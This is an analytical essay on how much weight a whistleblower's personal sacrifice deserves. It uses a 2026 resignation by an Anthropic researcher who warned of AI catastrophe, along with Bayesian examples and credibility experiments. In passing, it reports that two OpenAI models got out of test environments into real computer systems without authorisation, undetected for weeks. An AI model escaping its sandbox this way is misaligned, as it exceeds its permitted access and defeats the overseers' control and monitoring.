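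Lambert's main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will get good enough at AI research to build better versions of itself, which then build better ones still. He expects the gains to be much smaller, because models lack intuition and creativity in many areas and because people still have to decide how an organisation spends its computing power. He admits that the researchers who disagree with him have forecast AI's abilities better than he has, again and again. He just doesn't think that this makes them right about the next step. (Lambert has a stake as well, which he discloses. He supports AI models that anyone can download, and governments may restrict those if fear of AI grows.)

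He also thinks that life inside the companies distorts judgement. He says employees work with a "religious energy", especially at Anthropic. If so, an employee might come to expect catastrophe whether or not it was likely, and no sacrifice could reveal that failure of competence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was wrongly certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. One anecdote about an unnamed engineer can't establish how often insiders make such mistakes, but it does show that someone who has worked at the company can still be wrong.

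Other critics noticed that Coxon had arranged the publicity. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before his posts, and three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon had told advocacy groups in advance, and regards this as normal practice rather than a conspiracy. That seems right. The publicity doesn't help a listener judge his motives, since a person who believes that millions of lives are at stake would want the widest possible audience, and so would a person who wants to be famous.

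Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Lichtenberg reported that a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

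None of them gave up a job to say so, and Amodei's agreement suggests that they weren't risking much. But their statements are better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than Coxon's resignation is, because Hubinger, for example, was stating his own opinion. They don't confirm every detail of what Coxon wrote. Coxon had written that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years.

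### Signing a letter and losing a job

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signers and Nolan more than 1,300. Signing required little personal sacrifice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic had also signed, so junior researchers had little reason to fear that signing would displease their bosses.

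The letter is useful because its thousand-plus signers can't all be on the fringe, whereas a single resignation can come from the most alarmed person in a large company. The signers are still a minority of the workforce. If 20,000 people could have signed (an invented figure), 1,300 signatures would be 6.5 percent, and nobody knows how many of the others disagreed, were nervous about signing or never opened the email. The signers also weren't independent of one another, since they had all just read that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test.

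The request was also mild enough that a person who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster could sign it as readily as one who thinks the chance is 50 percent. The signatures show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that they expect to die.

An employee who loses a job over a warning loses far more than someone who signs one, but may not have chosen to. Suppose that an AI company dismisses a safety researcher for giving sensitive information to an outside evaluator, and that she says talking to evaluators was her job. If she is right, she probably didn't expect the dismissal, so it shows little about how strongly she held her beliefs. Nor does it establish that the company punishes people who raise concerns, since a real breach of its rules would also explain it. Her messages to the evaluator and the rules in force at the time would be better evidence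 than her sacrifice.

### Agreements and laws that change the price

OpenAI's old exit agreement made criticism so expensive that former employees' silence before May 2024 is almost no evidence of whether they were content. Altman said the company never used the clause, but a threat that works never has to be carried out, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI employees published a letter in June 2024 that called for a "right to warn" about AI risks without reprisal. Some laws now provide some of this protection. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It protects employees who have reasonable cause for their belief, even if the belief proves false, so it is belief-based in the terms of the Hamburg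 experiments. The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

California's law would have done little for Coxon. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, and he trained models. It protects reports to officials and managers, not posts on X. The danger he described was also general and in the future.

The New York City Council has considered going further, with a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon and Kokotajlo were due to testify at the hearing in October. Because the city would pay only after recovering a fine, the bill resembles the American awards for exposing fraud, which do not seem to have attracted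 many false claims. It would encourage employees to report what a company has done, but it would not reward a forecast of extinction, since no company can be fined for something that may happen in 2030.

### Is the talk of danger marketing?

Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that the fears were not a marketing stunt. Someone taking part in a stunt would say the same, so the actions of the companies and their employees are better evidence.

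Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. A company in that position might like investors to hear that its technology will transform the world. It would be much less happy for them to hear from its head of alignment that the company has no plan for controlling that technology, or from a departing researcher that governments may need to ban further progress for a while. When CBS asked Anthropic about Coxon, the company talked about the strength of its safeguards.

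Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he owned none of the company. He does own part of OpenAI, though, and frightening talk that helped one company might help the other. But if he had wanted to profit from such talk, he could have stayed, as Hubinger did, and held equity in both.

The theory also doesn't fit the history well, because fears of an AI catastrophe were common among researchers before the present boom gave anyone much reason to fake them. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers, many of whom had no AI company to promote. Nolan notes that the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of it.

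The objection is stronger against executives. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger and published a plan to keep building at a more careful pace, and paddo remarks that he gave up nothing by agreeing. A chief executive who calls his product dangerous and himself the most responsible person to build it may be sincere, but he is also making a sales pitch. Anthropic's prospectus also mentions existential risks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies can be sued for leaving out a risk but rarely for including one, so their lawyers tend to list everything.

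A company that profits from a frightening claim may still be right. If the executives' warnings are marketing, there is one less reason to believe them, but that wouldn't make AI any safer.

### Belief, conduct and catastrophe

Coxon's sacrifice most strongly supports his claim about what insiders believe. He had worked beside these people for three years, and it would be hard for him to be wrong about whether they talked of human extinction. Suppose he had a 90 percent chance of concluding that many of them feared extinction if they did, and a 5 percent chance if they did not. For a listener who is sure he is sincere, the likelihood ratio is 18, which would raise a starting probability of 50 percent to 95 percent. Hubinger and the others then confirmed his claim.

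His resignation adds little to what the companies had already admitted about their conduct. That summer both announced that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems without authorisation, as Huamani reported. Lambert found from OpenAI's own account that the company had not known about some of the hacks for weeks. These admissions embarrassed the companies and contained details that outsiders could examine. Whether such a company is "acting responsibly" depends partly on how much risk the listener will accept.

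For the claim that catastrophe is likely, the sacrifice does least. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more cautious company, so it tends to attract people who already worry about AI. Suppose that 60 percent of its researchers would fear extinction if the danger were serious, and 50 percent would fear it if the danger were slight. Even perfect sincerity then gives a ratio of only 1.2, and a listener who began at 10 percent should move to about 12. The figures are invented, and a critic of Lambert's might say that insiders see evidence that would make the gap much wider. In that case the listener should ask for the evidence. (Lemoine was just as sincere about his chatbot.)

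Later events may not settle the matter either. If Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10 percent and correct, humanity would still have a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade, and if it did, most people would conclude that he had been wrong.

Ho, the researcher with $700,000 in OpenAI shares, also spoke against his financial interest. He can't sell the shares until some time after OpenAI goes public, yet he said publicly in July that the leading AI companies were overvalued. He told Roytburg that he doesn't believe in recursive self-improvement, because models are bad at proposing experiments and at recognising which results matter. His motives are mixed, since his new company will sell the AI companies training data for exactly those skills. But he had worked at OpenAI, as Coxon had, and seems equally sincere. They can't both be right about whether AI will soon improve itself, and a listener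 can't tell which one is by comparing what each stood to lose.

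## Do listeners give sacrifice the right weight?

According to the arithmetic in the earlier sections, a sacrifice should help a listener judge whether a speaker is sincere, and the listener should then ask separately whether she is likely to be right. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people respond to speakers who argue against their own interests, but they have seldom used a speaker who had lost a career.

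Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams ran the classic experiment in 1966. They gave students what looked like a newspaper interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

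The criminal hadn't sacrificed anything, since no judge would lengthen his sentence because of an interview. The result also doesn't show why readers believed him. They may have judged him sincere because he had no reason to lie, or competent because a criminal would know how easily people get away with crimes.

### Sincere but biased

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated the two in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. Students read about a small western town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it slowly and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. The researchers varied whether he had past ties to industry or to environmentalists, and whether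 he was speaking to company workers or to people who wanted a clean river.

If the lawyer was telling his audience what it wanted to hear, the students thought he was insincere. If he had past ties to environmentalists, they believed he was sincere but thought his background had distorted his view of the facts, so they understood that an honest speaker can be wrong. In both cases he was less persuasive than when his position surprised them.

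They were also right to give more weight to the surprising speech. Suppose the environmentalist would conclude that the river was in danger 95 percent of the time when it was and 70 percent of the time when it wasn't. His sincere opinion has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. If the industry lawyer would reach that conclusion 50 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it wasn't, his opinion has a ratio of 5. By the same reasoning, a resignation over AI risk is stronger evidence if the researcher used to think the risk was nonsense than if she has feared it since college.

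Wood's follow-up experiment used 288 female students and an invented student called Jim, who argued for or against restricting pornography on campus. Some readers already knew his views on free speech, which made his position either predictable or surprising. They rated him equally sincere either way, but less biased when he surprised them. The effect on their own opinions was too weak to rule out chance, and the thesis is inconsistent about the direction of that effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people judge speakers than about what persuades them.

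Readers in the same study remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was surprising than when they knew nothing about his background. Wood attributes this to readers seeing less need to think about what he had said once they had decided he was unbiased. If listeners treat a resignation the same way, it could make them less likely to check the warning. However, an earlier study by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite for subjects that mattered more to students, such as their job prospects. People may therefore pay closer attention to a warning that affects them personally.

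Listeners can also take account of expertise. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to judge the value of used cars from estimates by friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral parties, some of whom knew more about cars than others. Estimates from more expert sources had more influence. But the researchers told participants how expert and how partial each source was, while someone watching an interview with a whistleblower has to work that out alone.

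### Eating the mushroom

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people learn from others partly by watching for what he called credibility-enhancing displays, actions that would be a good idea for someone who held a belief but a serious mistake for someone who didn't. His example is a person who says a certain mushroom is safe to eat. Anyone can say so, but only someone who believes it will eat one, so eating it separates believers from pretenders, much as education separated Spence's job applicants.

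*Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on a campaign to sell home solar panels in 58 American towns. A volunteer in each town encouraged neighbours to sign up. Volunteers who bought panels through the programme recruited 62.8 percent more residents than those who didn't.

The keenest volunteers may have both bought panels and worked harder. Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested this using volunteers whose roofs were unsuitable for panels, for example because of shade, which should be unrelated to how hard they worked. The effect remained, but its size is less certain, since a near-final draft of the paper put it at 38 percent, for 56 towns.

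The researchers then ran three online experiments with 1,805 people in total. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from a volunteer and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 5.1 if he had installed them himself and 4.0 if he hadn't, a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation. The effect was smaller in the third experiment, at a third of a standard deviation, for four less popular causes, such as replacing a lawn with greener ground cover.

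The second experiment is the most useful here. In it, 399 people were told that they had accidentally overheard the volunteer say in confidence what he really thought of solar power.

| What readers overheard | He had installed panels | Average likelihood of installing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| He privately believed in solar power | No | 4.9 |
| He privately doubted it | Yes | 2.5 |

Readers gave much more weight to what he believed than to whether he had installed panels. Once they knew his belief, installing panels added only 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.1 in the first experiment. If installing panels shows only that he is sincere, it should have added nothing. The remaining 0.4 could mean that people give an action more weight than it deserves, or just that some readers weren't sure the overheard remark was honest.

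These readers did treat the man's sincerity as evidence that he was right. Learning that he believed in solar panels made them keener to buy some, although the researchers had asked them what he believed, not whether he was right. That inference is reasonable for a household purchase, because someone who has priced panels for his own roof probably knows whether they save money. It would be less reasonable for a forecast like the battery engineer's. Solar panels are also an odd sort of sacrifice, since most buyers start saving money within a few years.

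### The scientist's electricity bill

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, studied what happens when a speaker avoids a sacrifice that listeners expect. They asked 3,646 Americans to read about a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised people to save energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When an audience member asked about his own home, he described either a modest house with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill.

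On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, he scored 0.51 with the low bill and 0.07 with the high one. The same three researchers had found a similar gap in 2016, 0.55 to 0.00. Support for his policy differed by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and for renewable energy the difference could have been due to chance. The high bill therefore lowered his credibility by 22 percent of the scale's range and support for his policy by only about 5 percent, so people seem to have lost more faith in him than in the carbon tax.

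It is harder to say whether people lost faith in the researcher's sincerity, his expertise or both. The credibility score combines six statements. Three are about whether he is sincere, follows his own advice and has good reasons for his behaviour. The others are about his authority on climate science, the quality of his advice and his credibility in general. The first three could account for the whole fall of 0.44, which is about five points on the original 24-point range. People may also have decided that a researcher with a big house knew less about climate science, which would be a mistake, but the combined score can't show whether they did.

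Listeners don't seem to judge the size of a sacrifice very carefully. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that people reacted more to a researcher's energy use at home than to his flying, although flying adds far more to his carbon footprint. They may have excused the flights as part of his job. In a second experiment by Attari and colleagues, with 1,772 people, a researcher who had stopped wasting energy was about as credible as one with a low footprint. Listeners may also forgive an insider who spends years building a dangerous product before resigning.

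### What nobody has tested

Recent experiments on AI warnings have varied the message rather than what the speaker had sacrificed. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human terms had a negligible immediate effect on readers, while material about AI's risks changed their views within a single session. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

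These people had chosen to attend, so they don't represent the public. But the result suggests that a warning moves newcomers most, and newcomers are the least able to judge whether a speaker is competent. They may have little except the speaker's apparent sincerity to go on.

No experiment appears to have varied how much an AI insider gave up and then asked listeners both whether she believed her warning and whether it was true. The closest work on whistleblowers, by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, compared firsthand reports with secondhand ones, but did not compare reports by how much the whistleblower gave up. A proper test would also vary the speaker's expertise. Researchers could then tell some listeners that she is certainly sincere. If those listeners still became more worried on learning that she lost her pension as well as her job, they would be giving her sacrifice too much weight.

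### A hundred million views

Most people hear about a resignation because somebody shared it, so they also see how others reacted. Lichtenberg compared the reach of three similar resignation posts. Jan Leike's drew 6.1 million views in 2024, Mrinank Sharma's reached about 1 million in February 2026, and Jacob Coxon's passed 100 million that September.

As far as anyone knows, Coxon did not give up a hundred times as much as Sharma, and a broadly similar warning can't have become a hundred times as likely to be true in seven months. Lichtenberg explains the difference mostly by timing. Coxon's audience was already uneasy about the industry. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent of Americans in one poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing.

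Attention to a danger can then grow through repetition, in a process Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind, so each mention makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to mention it. Some also repeat the claim because their friends would disapprove if they didn't. This can happen whether the danger is real or imaginary, because the process depends on repetition rather than evidence.

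In an information cascade, people reason sensibly from what others do, but the crowd can still be wrong. Suppose that a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and that each reader has a private hunch that is right two times in three. Readers announce their opinions one at a time. If the first two both say the warning is true, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. A third reader whose own hunch is that it is false should cut those odds to 2 to 1. That still favours the warning, so she agrees with the others, and so does everyone after her, for the same reason.

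The millionth endorsement then adds no evidence, because only the first two readers relied on their own judgement. Both are wrong one time in nine and both are right four times in nine. If they disagree, their judgements cancel out and the next two readers start again. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however large it grows. If a million readers had written down their judgements separately, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

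A view of Coxon's post is weaker evidence than even an empty endorsement, since many people who saw it must have scrolled past or thought it was silly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published three weeks later, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but it can't show how many were concerned before he resigned.

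Members of Congress reacted within days, and dozens called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. But one senior Democrat told him, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Wood found a mild form of this reaction. Her readers thought Jim was less objective when he took an extreme position, though it didn't make him less persuasive. Judging warnings this way has a weakness, because an accurate description of an extreme danger will also sound extreme.

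### The disgruntled employee

An employer who wants people to ignore a warning has a reason to draw attention to the whistleblower instead, usually by calling them a disgruntled employee. Listeners who give too much weight to a sacrifice may also give too much weight to this charge, because in both cases they are judging the person rather than the product.

A company would accuse almost anyone who embarrassed it of holding a grudge, so the accusation alone is weak evidence. It becomes informative when someone outside the company can confirm it and the grudge is older than the warning. Suppose a reporter finds emails showing that the battery engineer was furious with her managers about a lost promotion before she tested any cells. Suppose also that a non-believer with a grudge like hers has a one in 20 chance of giving up a job to warn the public, rather than the earlier one in 500. The likelihood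 ratio of her warning then falls from 3.7 to 1.5, and the probability of danger falls from 29 to 14 percent.

That is a serious loss of credibility, but 14 percent is still more than the 10 percent the listener started with. A grudge is a reason to ignore the warning, but it doesn't suggest that the battery is safe. The warning would be evidence of safety only if engineers who didn't believe in the danger were more likely to speak up than those who did.

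A grudge can also affect competence. An engineer who despises her managers may sincerely read an ambiguous test as proof of their carelessness. If this raised her chance of condemning a sound cell from 20 to 40 percent, the ceiling on her likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 2. A colleague who has no quarrel with the managers could help by reading the same log.

The charge that an insider is disgruntled means much less if the grudge came after the warning. An engineer who spends a year reporting burning battery cells to managers who ignore her will probably end up disgruntled, and more so if they fire her. Her anger then comes from the dispute and can't explain why she raised the problem. The charge is also irrelevant to anything a listener can check without her. The dossier on Jeffrey Wigand, for example, had no bearing on what his company's handbook contained.

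Attacks on a speaker may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles that they attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The students at first discounted the articles from untrustworthy sources, but weeks later they had stopped connecting the claims with their sources, and their scepticism had faded. The trusted sources lost much of their advantage over the same period. A listener who accepted a warning because the speaker gave up her job may therefore still believe it after forgetting why, and be less likely to reconsider when someone tests the claim.
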